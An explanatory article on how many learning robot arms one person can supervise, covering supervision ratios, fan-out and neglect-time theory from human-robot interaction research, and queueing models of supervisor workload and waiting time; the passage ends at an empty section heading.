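# How many learning robots one person can safely supervise

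## What a person does when overseeing robots that learn by trial

In robot learning, a machine acquires a skill from examples and practice instead of having an engineer program each movement. The skill is stored in a policy, a learned program that turns the robot's camera images and an instruction ("fold the shirt") into movements. Many policies start from demonstrations, in which people steer the robot through the task repeatedly and a neural network learns to imitate them. The resulting robot usually succeeds some of the time. To improve it, many teams let robots try the task on their own, record the attempts and train on the recordings. This is usually called autonomous data collection, although a person nearly always stands by. The cost of the data depends heavily on how many robots that person can look after.

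### The data-collection cycle

*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the cycle that the company Physical Intelligence used to teach robot arms to fold laundry, assemble cardboard boxes and make espresso. The robots attempt the task on their own using the current policy. Each attempt is called a rollout, and somebody labels it a success or a failure. During some rollouts an expert stands ready to take over and show the right movement. The team then trains a second network to estimate, from the camera images, how far a rollout is from success, and uses those estimates to mark which recorded actions helped. They train the policy on the marked recordings, put the new version on the robots and repeat the cycle. One round often produced a large gain, and on the hardest tasks the number of successful completions per hour more than doubled.

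Data collection and training can also overlap. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks while a central computer kept updating the robots' shared policy and periodically sent them a new version.

Robots that learn by trial need a person because their attempts happen in a physical room. *Physical AI*, a survey of the field by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), points out that every real attempt uses time, equipment and often human effort, and that a failure may break something or leave the robot in a position it cannot continue from.

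### The supervisor's five jobs

"Supervising" covers at least five kinds of work: watching, stopping, correcting, resetting and labelling.

Watching the robots for trouble produces nothing visible, so it is easy to leave out when accounting for a supervisor's work. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, call the need for constant vigilance a "human bottleneck", citing fatigue, delay and cost.

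Stopping means ending the policy's control of a robot before the rollout is over. When correcting, the person also drives the robot through the difficult part, and the recording becomes training data. An intervention is any act by which a person stops a robot or takes control of it during a rollout. Teleoperation is a person's direct control of a robot, from beside it or from another room. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *HELP*, a project at Shanghai AI Laboratory, that a good teleoperator often needs weeks or even months of training. Amin and colleagues add that taking over mid-task is disruptive, and that even experts do not do it with consistent quality.

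Resetting means putting the robot and the objects back in place so that the next rollout can start. It is often the biggest job, and it is the one that puts a person's hand within reach of the arm. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, discarded two attempts that began while someone was still moving the cube by hand. The robots in *HELP* lock themselves during a reset for this reason.

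Labelling a rollout means recording whether it succeeded. This takes seconds, but training depends on it. In the 96-robot fleet described in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), no rollout enters training until an operator has labelled it.

Engineers can automate some of these jobs, and different projects automate different ones. *From Pretraining to Proficiency* (2026) compares four training methods by whether a person must act during rollouts, judge success or restore the scene. One method needs a person for all three. The paper's own method mostly needs no one for these jobs, but on a task with earbuds a person still checked the labels and restored the scene when the robot could not. Telrandhe and Sharma removed most manual resets by using two policies, one that puts a cube in a tray and one that takes it out, so each resets the scene for the other. A person had to step in only when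 the cube ended up out of reach.

### One invented hour

Suppose one person oversees four robot arms that pack cups into boxes. Each rollout lasts three minutes, and the arm is ready to start again a minute later. These times are close to the 96-robot fleet's medians of 3.2 minutes per rollout and 4.1 minutes per full cycle. If no arm ever had to wait, the four would complete 60 rollouts an hour. Suppose also that one rollout in five needs a correction. Apart from the timings, the assumed figures are guesses, chosen to be reasonable.

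| Job | Times in the hour | Time each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | 60 | 5 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Resetting | 60 | 30 seconds | 30 minutes |
| Correcting | 12 | 60 seconds | 12 minutes |
| Stopping | 4 | 15 seconds | 1 minute |

That makes 48 minutes of work and leaves 12 for watching. In the same hour, the four arms move for a total of 180 minutes.

The total looks tolerable until two arms need attention at once. For example, while the person is putting cups back on the second table, the third arm grips a cup askew. The person notices half a minute later and uses the controller to steer that arm through the rest of the task, which takes a minute and all their attention. Meanwhile, the fourth arm sweeps a cup onto the floor, and the first arm finishes and stands idle. When the person looks up, they don't know what the fourth arm did. They label the first arm's rollout a success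 because its box looks fine, but they didn't see whether the arm banged a cup against the table on the way.

Resets take the most time in this calculation. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) tested seven policies on cheap desktop arms, with one operator covering three work cells. The operator spent about ten seconds of active work on each rollout, including reset and scoring (estimated afterwards, not timed). At that speed, the invented hour would contain 23 minutes of work instead of 48. But the *ArmnetBench* rollouts were short, averaging about 25 seconds in the released recordings after trimming, so three cells running without a break would need the operator for roughly 30 seconds in every 35. Even supervision that its organisers describe as light can take up most of a person's time if the robots work fast enough.

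### What a supervision ratio counts

The supervision ratio is the number of robots running at once for each person responsible for them. One person responsible for five robots is a ratio of 1:5. Projects often report this ratio, but it is hard to interpret without further facts.

The ratio of people to robots depends partly on who counts as a supervisor. *HELP* has two people for twelve robots, a ratio of 1:6, but neither person looks after six. A floor operator walks among all twelve robots and watches them, so the ratio for watching is closer to 1:12. The floor operator also resets the scenes and presses a key on a portable keyboard when a robot needs rescuing. A teleoperator sits elsewhere with a virtual-reality headset and takes over whichever robot the system routes to it. The jobs are split because switching between them wastes time and attention, so two people with one job each may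 manage more than two people who each do everything for six robots.

The ratio of people to robots also depends on which robots are counted. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind project, used 53 robots over seven months, but the number running at once peaked at just over 20. In the 96-robot fleet, an average of 65 were executing a rollout at any moment outside the lunch break. If twelve people (an invented number) had staffed that fleet, the ratio would be 1:8 counting every robot present and about 1:5 counting only those in motion. Both ratios are valid. A robot waiting for its reset adds to somebody's workload, but because it is standing still, it matters much less when judging what might go wrong in the next few seconds.

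A remote teleoperator can switch between robots without walking, but cannot pick up a fallen cup or pull a plug, and depends on the connection. *HELP* describes an assistance program built for moments when the headset's commands arrive late or not at all.

Last, a ratio doesn't show who else is in the room. The *ArmnetBench* arms are small and work inside low cardboard walls on a table. The *AutoRT* robots, with one person to every three to five of them, drove around offices, kitchens and cafeterias where staff came and went. The same 1:3 ratio would therefore describe very different conditions in the two settings.

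### How learning robots differ from finished ones

A welding arm on a car production line repeats a movement that engineers have already checked, so its supervisor mostly waits for something to break. A learning robot fails often, at least early on. In *ArmnetBench*, 1,739 of 2,518 policy rollouts (69%) failed. Ahn and colleagues collected most of their data with a simple scripted routine that succeeded 21% of the time, and a learned policy they also tried succeeded in under 5% of its attempts. Failures also take longer than successes, because a stuck robot tends to keep trying until its time runs out. In the first session that Telrandhe and Sharma logged, the 5 failures among 11 attempts took up 56% of the time the arm spent executing its policies.

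Some of these failures are useful for training. The 96-robot project takes the last few seconds before each failure, searches its successful rollouts for similar moments, and trains more heavily on what the robots did in those moments. In a test with 16 robots, switching this search off cut the success rate on a phone-packing task from 86.7% to 64.2%. The floor operator in *HELP* deliberately arranges objects in ways the policy is known to handle badly. Teams disagree about whether to train on the failed movements themselves. Amin and colleagues can train on whole failed rollouts, with the unhelpful actions marked as such. Zhai and colleagues found no reliable way to learn from bad actions with their training method, and removed those actions.

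Stopping every robot at the first sign of trouble prevents damage but produces poor data, and waiting to see what happens sometimes lets something break. The operator in *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026) followed the sensible rule of stepping in when failure is imminent but still recoverable. This requires judging how close each robot is to a failure it can't recover from, which is much harder than noticing that something has gone wrong, and harder still with several robots.

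The failure rate also changes during training. In that same project, the share of recorded movement that came from the human fell from 15–20% early in training to 0–3% near the end. A supervisor who struggled to keep up with two robots at first could be idle with the same two later, and the obvious response is to add robots. But an update can also make a policy worse. When the 96-robot team trained with only eight robots, the policies for two of the five tasks ended up less reliable than the ones they had started from. And a better policy may behave in unfamiliar ways. After one round of training in *HELP*, the robots succeeded more often but took longer, because they had learned to recover from mistakes. So a supervisor's sense of when a robot is about to fail, built up over hours of watching, is based partly on a policy that is no longer running.

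### Two questions behind one number

A supervision ratio can measure two different things. The first is how many robots one person can keep running, reset, labelled and corrected, with little idle time. Researchers in human-robot interaction have studied this for decades as fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate at once. The second is how many robots one person can watch and still stop any one of them before it injures someone or breaks something.

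The invented hour shows that one person may be able to keep many more arms busy than they can safely supervise. If the arms learned to reset their own scenes and a camera system took over the labelling, the person's work would drop from 48 minutes to 13. That is a little over three minutes per arm, so in theory they could keep about 18 arms busy. But they would have no more time to react when an arm swings towards somebody's hand, and they would have 18 arms to watch.

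Project reports often give evidence only on the first question. *Recova* (2026), for example, describes a system that recovers from many of its own failures, and argues that one operator can supervise several stations because the robots need help only at a few handover points. That is a sound argument about workload, but it gives little evidence about whether the operator could stop a robot in time. The software monitor in *Recova* periodically checks whether the task is complete, not whether an arm is about to hit something. Whether a person could prevent the collision depends on how long the dangerous movement takes and where that person is looking, and a count of requests for help measures neither.

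## Fan-out and neglect tolerance

The figure of 18 arms came from dividing an hour by the minutes of attention each arm needs per hour. Researchers in human-robot interaction worked out the theory behind this division in the early 2000s, mostly with small wheeled robots, many of them simulated, that navigated around obstacles. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich wanted to measure how far a robot stretches a person's attention, starting with what happens when the person looks away.

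### Neglect time and interaction time

Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot in a field of trees and rocks. The user gives it a direction and a distance, and it drives until it has covered the distance or met an obstacle, then stops and waits. Its effectiveness is the speed at which it approaches its target, so after a single command its effectiveness stays level for a while and then drops to zero. Because obstacles lie at different distances, the average over many commands slopes downwards the longer the user stays away. They call this slope a neglect curve, and expected each robot to have a characteristic one for a given kind of terrain, falling sooner where the rocks are denser.

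To get a number from the curve, someone has to choose the lowest acceptable performance. Neglect time is how long a person can leave the robot alone before its performance falls below that threshold. A robot with a long neglect time has a high neglect tolerance.

Interaction time is how long the person must then attend to the robot to bring it back to acceptable performance. In their 2003 paper, Olsen and Goodrich mostly use a looser term, "interaction effort", because an observer can time a hand on a joystick but can't see when a user starts thinking about a robot. They divide the effort into choosing which robot to help, grasping its situation, planning what it should do and giving the command. Giving the command rarely takes the most effort. They suspected that grasping the situation most limits the number of robots per person, however capable the robots become, because the person must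 repeat it at every switch. The supervisor in the invented hour, who looked up and didn't know what the fourth arm had done, would have had to work that out before helping it.

The two times together give the share of a person's time that one robot takes up, which the paper calls robot attention demand:

Robot attention demand = interaction time ÷ (interaction time + neglect time)

The person's free time equals 1 minus the attention demand. Driving a car has an attention demand close to 1, so it leaves almost no free time. Free time can't be observed directly, so Olsen and Goodrich suggest giving the user a second task, such as mental arithmetic, and checking whether they get more of it done when the robot or its controls improve.

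### Deriving fan-out

Take a robot that runs for 10 minutes alone and then needs 1 minute of help. Its full cycle lasts 11 minutes, so its attention demand is 1/11, or about 9%. While it runs alone, the person can spend one minute on each of ten other robots, and by then the first one needs help again. That makes eleven robots: the ten that fit into the neglect time, plus the original one. Fan-out is therefore:

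Fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1 = 1 ÷ robot attention demand

Fan-out depends only on the ratio of the two times. Doubling the neglect time to 20 minutes raises the fan-out to 21, and so does cutting the help to 30 seconds. If the help takes two minutes, the fan-out drops to 6.

In the invented hour, each arm took 12 of the person's 60 minutes. That is an attention demand of 0.2 and a fan-out of 5, so the person was already near the limit with four arms. The *ArmnetBench* operator, who had three work cells, spent about 10 seconds on each rollout of about 25 seconds, which gives a fan-out of 3.5.

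A longer neglect time doesn't always help. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that can reason for itself for long periods but accepts instructions only as statements in formal logic. Writing the instructions would take more time than the robot's independence saves. They also point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, since it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. Suppose the 10-minute robot runs at half speed, so its neglect time becomes 20 minutes. The fan-out rises from 11 to 21, but 21 robots at half speed do the work of 10.5 at full speed. A project that reported only its supervision ratio would seem to have nearly doubled its efficiency while collecting slightly less data.

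The derivation assumes that the ten other robots need help one after another, never two at once, and that the person notices each one at the right moment and turns to it without losing any time. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, who worked with humanoid soccer robots, objected in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (2010) that the model assumes ideal switching in sequence and ignores false alarms. Robots that need help at random moments also form queues, so some wait even when the average workload looks manageable.

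### Activity time in place of neglect time

Olsen and Wood tested the theory with people and simulated robots in *Fan-out* (2004), but their data did not fit it. They had measured neglect time by placing a robot at a random spot, giving it a random goal and timing it until it arrived or stopped making progress. Videotapes showed that this consistently overestimated how long users left robots alone. Users redirected robots early when they saw them heading for a dead end, and gave shorter tasks to robots they didn't trust. Robots also often kept moving while a user dealt with them, which the measurement didn't capture.

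Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time, which runs from a user's command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Fan-out then becomes activity time divided by interaction time. This formula needs no separate "plus one" because activity time equals the neglect time plus whatever part of the interaction time the robot spends working. That part is all of the interaction time for a car, which moves the whole time its driver steers it, and none of it for a factory robot that stands still while a technician sets it up.

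For the 10-minute robot, this gives 11 if the robot keeps working while the person helps it and 10 if it stands still. The person looks after eleven robots either way, but in the second case one of them is always idle. Both cases occur in robot learning, since an arm produces training data during a correction but not during a reset. The number of robots working can therefore be lower than the number on the floor even if the supervisor never falls behind.

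Olsen and Wood measured fan-out by giving each participant 18 simulated robots, more than anyone could use, and counting how many were active on average. They could instead have added robots until total output stopped rising, but that would have needed many more runs. They had no way to time interaction directly, so they computed it by dividing activity time by fan-out, which made their test of the formula indirect. If the formula was right, robots with the same controls should produce the same computed interaction time, however intelligent the robots were.

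Olsen and Wood used three kinds of robot. The simple one drove straight at its goal and stopped at any obstacle. The bouncing one deflected off obstacles but got trapped in dead ends. The planning one could see a short distance around itself and worked out a path. Participants dragged goals around a map, which hid unexplored areas, to send the robots through a maze until they had touched all ten targets. Some early paid participants did not try very hard, so the researchers organised races with cash prizes for groups of eight people. Each person ran eight races in the first competition, for a total of 64 runs.

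| Robot | 35% of maze blocked | 22% blocked | 35% blocked, small screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 (3.06) | 1.84 (2.88) | 1.12 (4.48) |
| Bouncing | 2.94 (2.77) | 3.36 (3.38) | 2.47 (3.47) |
| Planning | 5.11 (2.88) | 9.09 (2.69) | 3.97 (3.63) |

*Mean fan-out, with computed interaction time in brackets, from the races that Olsen and Wood ran.*

In the first two conditions, fan-out varied between robots by a factor of more than three, but the computed interaction times did not differ by a statistically significant amount, which supports the formula. On the small screen, users had to scroll, and interaction time rose by 25% to 46%, as expected with worse controls.

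The simple robot on the small screen doesn't fit the pattern. Its interaction time was much longer than the other two, although the controls were the same. Its fan-out was barely over 1, so the user was practically driving a single robot. Olsen and Wood noticed that these users did very little planning and mostly entered commands. The formula seems to fail when supervising turns into driving, which may also happen in a robot-learning project early in training, when the policy fails constantly.

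A fourth competition varied the robots' speed. For the bouncing robot, the slowest setting gave a fan-out of 4.44 and an interaction time of 3.51. At five times that speed, fan-out was 1.62 and interaction time was 2.53. Olsen and Wood attribute the longer interaction time at the slow setting to monitoring more robots and switching between them. If they are right, interaction time grows with the number of robots, and using the time spent helping one robot in the formula will overestimate fan-out.

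### Mixed teams and performance curves

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) aims to predict a team's performance from measurements of individual robots. It also covers teams whose robots differ, as they usually do when a project trains several tasks at once.

A team passes the feasibility test if the person can help all the other robots before any one robot's neglect time runs out. Suppose two arms have reliable policies, with 10 minutes of neglect time and 1 minute of interaction time each. A third arm has a new policy that lasts 2 minutes alone and needs 2 minutes of help. The person has just enough time to help the two reliable arms while the new one runs alone, so the team is feasible. Adding a third reliable arm would make the team fail the test. Without the new arm, the same person could run eleven reliable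 arms, so one poor policy can use up most of a supervisor's capacity.

The test is stricter than necessary because it leaves time to visit every other robot in each gap, while the reliable arms need a visit only every 11 minutes. With perfect timing, the person could supervise five reliable arms beside the new one. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* supports this more generally. It uses mathematical analysis and simulations to show that the order in which a person helps robots changes the maximum team size, which was always at least equal to fan-out. This seems to contradict the overestimates that Olsen and Wood found, but their participants were students who distrusted their robots, while this paper's teams were simulated.

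To measure the two times, Crandall and colleagues had forty students guide simulated robots through mazes. Each student worked with one robot for as long as they liked, clicked a button when finished, and then had to guide a second robot or solve two-digit sums for a set period before returning to the first. Each robot's performance was its progress towards the goal as a share of the progress it could have made at top speed. From 120 ten-minute sessions, the team drew one curve for how performance decays during neglect and another for how it recovers when the person comes back.

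One study compared three ways of controlling a robot: steering it with a joystick, telling it what to do at the next junction, and laying out a series of points for it to follow. After 30 seconds of neglect, a robot following points was still working at about 40% of capacity, while the other two had stopped or nearly stopped. Joystick-steered robots needed almost constant attention to average even 30%.

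These curves also show how much fan-out depends on the threshold. A supervisor who accepts 40% of capacity can leave the point-following robot for half a minute. One who wants 60% has to return sooner, which lowers the fan-out even though the robot and controls are the same. Crandall and colleagues treat the threshold as the designer's choice and set it by average performance. They also mention alternatives, such as being 90% confident that the robot won't fail. A reported fan-out means little without its threshold, which is easy to leave out.

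The curves also show that performance keeps falling for a while after the person returns, until they understand what the robot is doing. Crandall and colleagues included this switching effect in their model but left a fuller study of it to later work.

In the simulator, following a series of points had been the better method overall. When eight students drove a real robot through a condemned building, with Tetris as the secondary task, giving an instruction at each junction now achieved higher peak performance, though its performance still decayed faster with neglect. The real robot could not always locate itself exactly, so the points that users placed on the map didn't always match the building. Neglect times measured in a simulator may therefore poorly predict neglect times for real robots, and learned policies also often behave differently outside simulation.

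In the last study, Crandall and colleagues measured 13 people, used the results to predict how long teams of three robots would take to find nine goals, and then had 24 other people run those teams. The predictions were close in simple mazes. In complicated mazes, the teams with simpler robots finished much faster than predicted, because the overloaded participants had stationed robots in different regions and ignored any robot with no goal nearby. The model didn't account for this strategy because it treats each robot as having its own job, but any robot could collect any goal.

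This failure reflects well on the participants, but their approach worked only because ignoring a robot had no consequences. Robots that practise tasks at separate tables don't share goals, so the independence assumption suits them better. But ignoring one of those robots at least loses data, and the robot may be moving while it is ignored.

### From three people per robot to sixteen robots per person

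*Beyond Robot Fan-Out* (Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, 2010) reports a range from two or three operators per robot, in search and rescue, to 12 to 16 robots per operator, in work on uncrewed aircraft. Most of this difference, which is at least 24-fold, comes from how much of the steering, navigation and sensor work the robots do themselves. Neither end of the range is therefore strong evidence of how many robots people in general can supervise.

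*A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) puts current practice at one robot per person or fewer, citing a 2005 paper on search and rescue. That ratio doesn't describe robot learning, where projects such as *AutoRT* and *HELP* had several robots per person.

Whetten and colleagues also question whether anyone should aim for the maximum. The formula assumes that a person starts and ends each visit to a robot at exactly the right moment, which they call "a severe limitation" because people rarely do. In one experiment, 48 people searched simulated buildings for bombs, alone or in pairs. People working alone kept an average of 3.47 robots active, and members of a pair kept 2.19 each. Pairs found fewer bombs per person, 3.56 against 5, but the groups were small and the difference wasn't statistically significant. In a harder version with mines, people in pairs reported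 less mental effort and answered 42% more questions on a side task.

The team then simulated one operator who could manage at most ten robots. Total output was highest when the operator used only half of this capacity, because the spare time let them return to robots before performance had fallen to the threshold. Two operators with five robots each also outperformed one operator with ten, even after a 20% penalty for time spent communicating. Whetten and colleagues acknowledge that the best amount of spare time depends on the simulation's settings, but the mechanism is more general. An operator at full fan-out reaches each robot only when its performance has fallen to the lowest acceptable level, so supervising the maximum number of robots doesn't necessarily get the most work done.

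### Robot capability and human estimates

By 2004 it was clear that neglect time mixes how long a robot can work alone with how long a person is willing to let it. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates the time a robot can operate self-sufficiently from the time a human estimates it can. The robot's ability sets an upper bound on fan-out, called potential fan-out. Actual fan-out falls further below this bound as the gap between the human's estimate and the robot's ability grows.

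With the 10-minute robot, an error in either direction reduces the number of productive robots. A supervisor who expects it to last only 4 minutes returns too early and has time for five robots instead of eleven. A supervisor who has eleven robots and expects each to last 15 minutes leaves every robot idle for 5 minutes of each 16-minute cycle. Even if the robots keep working while the person helps them, only about 7.6 of the eleven are productive on average. Putting that 15-minute estimate into the original formula would give a fan-out of 16, which these robots can't reach.

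Studying this requires knowing both quantities, so Perkins, Sevil and Johnson built two simulated escape rooms. In the first, a player directs robots one at a time to fetch coloured keys and open locks. The robots' speed is fixed, so the program can calculate exactly how long each will stay busy. The player estimates that time while instructing each robot. The player can't watch the robots move on the main map and sees only projected paths and countdown timers based on the player's own estimates. Each second, the program records how many robots are active. The second version adds traffic, walls and queues of commands, which make the robots' self-sufficient time harder to calculate.

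Perkins and colleagues found that the two most widely used earlier models overestimated fan-out and that their own was more accurate. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) confirmed the improvement in a more uncertain environment. It also found that the new model stays bounded after researchers calibrate it for measurement error, while the older models don't. Perkins's doctoral dissertation, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), describes the model as "significantly more accurate" across three successive experiments. Its abstract doesn't give the size of the gain, so the safest conclusion is that people can manage fewer robots than the older models predict.

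Perkins concludes that team size depends on how well the person's attention matches the robots' capability, and that greater autonomy alone is not enough to increase it. This matching is especially hard when robots learn, because each policy update can leave the supervisor's estimate of their capability out of date. A better policy might therefore not raise actual fan-out until the supervisor learns to trust it. If an update makes the policy worse, the supervisor keeps giving the robots the freedom that the previous policy justified.

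The dissertation also extends the model to people who command robots in groups. Group commands make larger teams possible, but the person can see and direct each robot less well.

### A threshold for performance, not for harm

Every version of fan-out described here depends on when a robot's performance becomes unacceptable. Performance means progress on the task, such as distance covered, targets found or locks opened. A robot that is about to hurt someone can score perfectly on all of these. For example, if a person's hand enters the path of an arm packing cups at full speed, the neglect curve stays flat until the collision, so by this measure the arm is still safe to neglect when it hits the hand.

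Olsen and Wood knew that the robots in their simulation never ran into each other or fell into holes, and they expected users to trust real robots less for this reason. They argued that lower trust would shorten activity time but would not affect the formula. That may be right for predicting how many robots people keep busy. But it means that danger changes the result only if it makes the user nervous, so the formula gives the same answer for a dangerous robot with a relaxed supervisor as for a harmless robot.

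The alternative threshold that Crandall and colleagues mention, 90% confidence that the robot won't fail, comes closer to a safety requirement. But it would still count a dropped cup and a crushed finger as one failure each, and a 10% chance of crushing a finger is far too high for an arm near people. Someone could define a separate neglect time for harm, which would last until the chance of injury passes a very small limit. If a robot can injure a person within a second of looking normal, this neglect time might be close to zero, even if the robot could pack cups alone all afternoon.

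At the 10-minute robot's full fan-out of 11, the supervisor attends to each robot for one minute in every eleven. If a robot starts a dangerous movement at a random moment, the supervisor is busy with a different robot ten times out of eleven. Their chance of stopping it then depends on whether they notice it and on the time to harm, and the fan-out formula includes neither.

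## Waiting when several robots need help at once

One person can look after eleven of the 10-minute robots only if each robot stops just as the person finishes with the previous one. Real robots fail at irregular times. Two arms may jam within the same few seconds, and then nothing happens for six minutes. The averages are the same, but the person can't spend the quiet minutes helping robots that haven't failed yet, so they can't make up the time a robot lost while waiting.

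The fan-out formula doesn't account for several robots needing help at once, and it assumes that the operator always turns to the right one. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, therefore argue that a model also needs waiting time, which is how long a robot that needs help stands still or continues unattended because the operator is busy or hasn't noticed. They treat the operator as the only server in a queue, helping one robot at a time.

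### A queue with one supervisor

Suppose that, on average, each robot runs for 10 minutes before it stops and needs help, and the person takes 1 minute to help it. Both times vary at random and follow an exponential distribution, the usual starting assumption in queueing theory. A robot that has already run for 9 minutes is therefore no more likely to stop in the next minute than one that has just started. Most stops take little time to resolve, but a few take much longer. A stopped robot waits until the person is free.

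In a fleet of five robots, each running robot stops once every 10 minutes on average, so the fleet produces 0.5 stops per minute when all five are running and 0.1 fewer for each robot that has stopped. The person restarts robots at a rate of 1 per minute whenever at least one has stopped. Over a long day, the number of stopped robots must rise from zero to one as often as it falls from one to zero, so the fleet spends half as much time with one robot stopped as with none. By the same reasoning, it spends 0.4 times as much time with two stopped as with one, which is 0.2 times the time with none.

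| Robots stopped | Time, relative to none stopped | Share of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 56.4% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 28.2% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 11.3% |
| 3 | 0.06 | 3.4% |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.7% |
| 5 | 0.0012 | 0.07% |

The middle column adds up to 1.7732, and dividing each entry by that total gives the last column. The supervisor is free 56.4% of the time and spends the other 43.6% handling robots. This share of working time is called the utilisation.

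The other results follow from the person being busy 43.6% of the time. Helping a robot takes an average of one minute, so the person restarts 0.436 robots per minute. Robots must stop at the same rate, and each running robot stops 0.1 times per minute, so an average of 4.36 of the five robots are running. Of the remaining 0.64, the person is helping 0.436 and 0.204 are waiting. Since 0.436 robots join the queue every minute, the average wait is 0.204 ÷ 0.436 = 0.47 minutes, or 28 seconds.

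A robot that stops has to wait if the person is already helping one of the other four. The same calculation for four robots gives a total of 1.5464, so the person is free for 1 ÷ 1.5464 = 65% of calls and busy for 35%. Robots that have to wait do so for 79 seconds on average.

| Robots | Running on average | Utilisation | Calls that find the person busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.36 | 44% | 35% | 28 s |
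| 8 | 6.62 | 66% | 59% | 65 s |
| 10 | 7.85 | 79% | 73% | 104 s |
| 11 | 8.37 | 84% | 79% | 129 s |
| 15 | 9.64 | 96% | 94% | 274 s |

*One supervisor, with robots that run for 10 minutes and need 1 minute of help, both on average.*

Going from five robots to ten increases total running time by 80% and makes the average wait nearly four times as long. The number of long waits grows even faster. With five robots, about one call in six waits more than a minute, and with ten robots, half do. At the full fan-out of eleven, ten robots would be running on average if none had to wait for help, but queueing reduces that to 8.4.

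Having the robots run for more regular periods doesn't shorten the waits. As long as the time needed to help a robot varies and the robots fail independently, any pattern of running times with a 10-minute average gives the same long-run figures. Even robots that always run for exactly 10 minutes soon fall out of step, because helping takes longer on some occasions than others. More uniform help times would shorten the waits. Robots in a learning project often share one policy, so a bad update or a change in the lighting can make them all fail more often on the same afternoon, which would make the waits longer than in the table.

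Small delays by the person also add up, because every robot further back in the queue has to wait through them. If the person needs an extra 15 seconds at each robot to work out what it has been doing, the average wait with ten robots rises from 104 to 179 seconds and the number running falls to 7.0.

### Adding waiting time to fan-out

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, put waiting time into the formula:

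Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Their waiting time (WT) is the sum of WTQ, when the operator is busy with another vehicle, and WTSA, when the operator has lost awareness of the situation and doesn't realise that a vehicle needs help. They write interaction time as IT(WTI) because a vehicle also waits while someone works on its problem. The time an operator spends working out a vehicle's situation after switching to it belongs mainly in WTI, not WTSA. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure this time separately, since cursor movements showed which vehicle the operator was handling but not when they had understood its situation. Nehme and Cummings count WTI as part of total waiting time but keep it inside interaction time in the formula, so the two versions agree.

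To measure the waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most with pilot or military training, each supervise four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. The drones flew themselves, and the operators changed plans when something unexpected happened. Each person did two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 such events and one with 13. On average, queueing accounted for 35 seconds of waiting, interaction for 82 seconds and unnoticed problems for 264 seconds, even though the researchers counted unnoticed problems only while the operator was doing nothing else. In a typical case, a drone circled over its target because its operator had forgotten to give the next command.

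Including these waits lowered the predicted number of drones per person by 36% to 67% in the busier session, depending on how much the software helped. The 36% drop occurred with the most automated version, in which the software armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Only three people tried each version, and the simulation ran several times faster than real time, so its times don't apply to a room of robot arms. But the queue in the previous section leaves out the time a supervisor takes to notice a problem. If the supervisor of the five robots took 30 seconds to notice each stop, the average delay before help began would rise from 28 to 57 seconds.

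The extended formula is awkward to use because a robot's waiting time depends on how many other robots there are. The formula gives a fan-out of 7.8 with the 28-second wait measured at five robots, and 4.7 with the 104-second wait at ten. Its fan-out matches the actual team size at between six and seven robots, so using a wait measured in a small team gives too high an answer. The formula can also push the answer too low. While one robot queues, the person is usually helping another, so adding queueing time to interaction time counts some of the person's minutes twice. Cummings and Mitchell present the result only as a more conservative upper limit, not as a prediction.

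Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once their utilisation passed 70%, so utilisation above that level is a simpler warning sign. In the worked queue example, adding a ninth robot takes the person past 70%. The invented hour, with its 48 minutes of work, was at 80%.

### How people behave as the team grows

A queue model assumes that the person serves robots in a sensible order at a steady pace. Crandall and Cummings (2007) tested this assumption in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*. They group measurements by whether they describe how well the person's time with a robot is spent (interaction efficiency), how well the robot does when ignored (neglect efficiency), or how well the person divides attention among robots (attention allocation efficiency). Queueing time depends on all three, but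 the original fan-out formula uses only the first two.

In one experiment, twelve people used two, four, six or eight simulated robots to fetch objects from a maze. Each session lasted eight minutes, and any robot still in the maze at the end was lost. Each lost robot cancelled out the gain from one object. The screen flagged robots that needed a new task or were running out of time. The number of objects collected rose with team size up to six robots and then levelled off, but people lost more robots with teams of six or eight than with smaller ones. They did best overall with four to six robots.

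Interaction time was only 2.3 seconds shorter with eight robots than with two. Neglect time grew sharply with team size, partly because people with two robots kept interfering when a route looked odd, while people with eight let the robots continue. Crandall and Cummings also used simulation to estimate which robot the person should have served at each moment. People chose the right one less often as the team grew, despite the flags.

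This makes it hard to use measurements from a small team to predict how many robots one person can supervise. The original formula's fan-out estimate rose almost in line with the number of robots in the team being measured. Adding waiting time made the estimates much more consistent, but they were below the four to six robots that actually worked best, as would be expected from double counting. None of the four published methods that Crandall and Cummings tried was reliable. Their own simulation, which included how people choose between robots, followed the right trend but became less accurate for team sizes further from the one they had measured. Timing an operator with two arms therefore gives rather little information about how that operator would manage eight.

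### Low utilisation with ten robots

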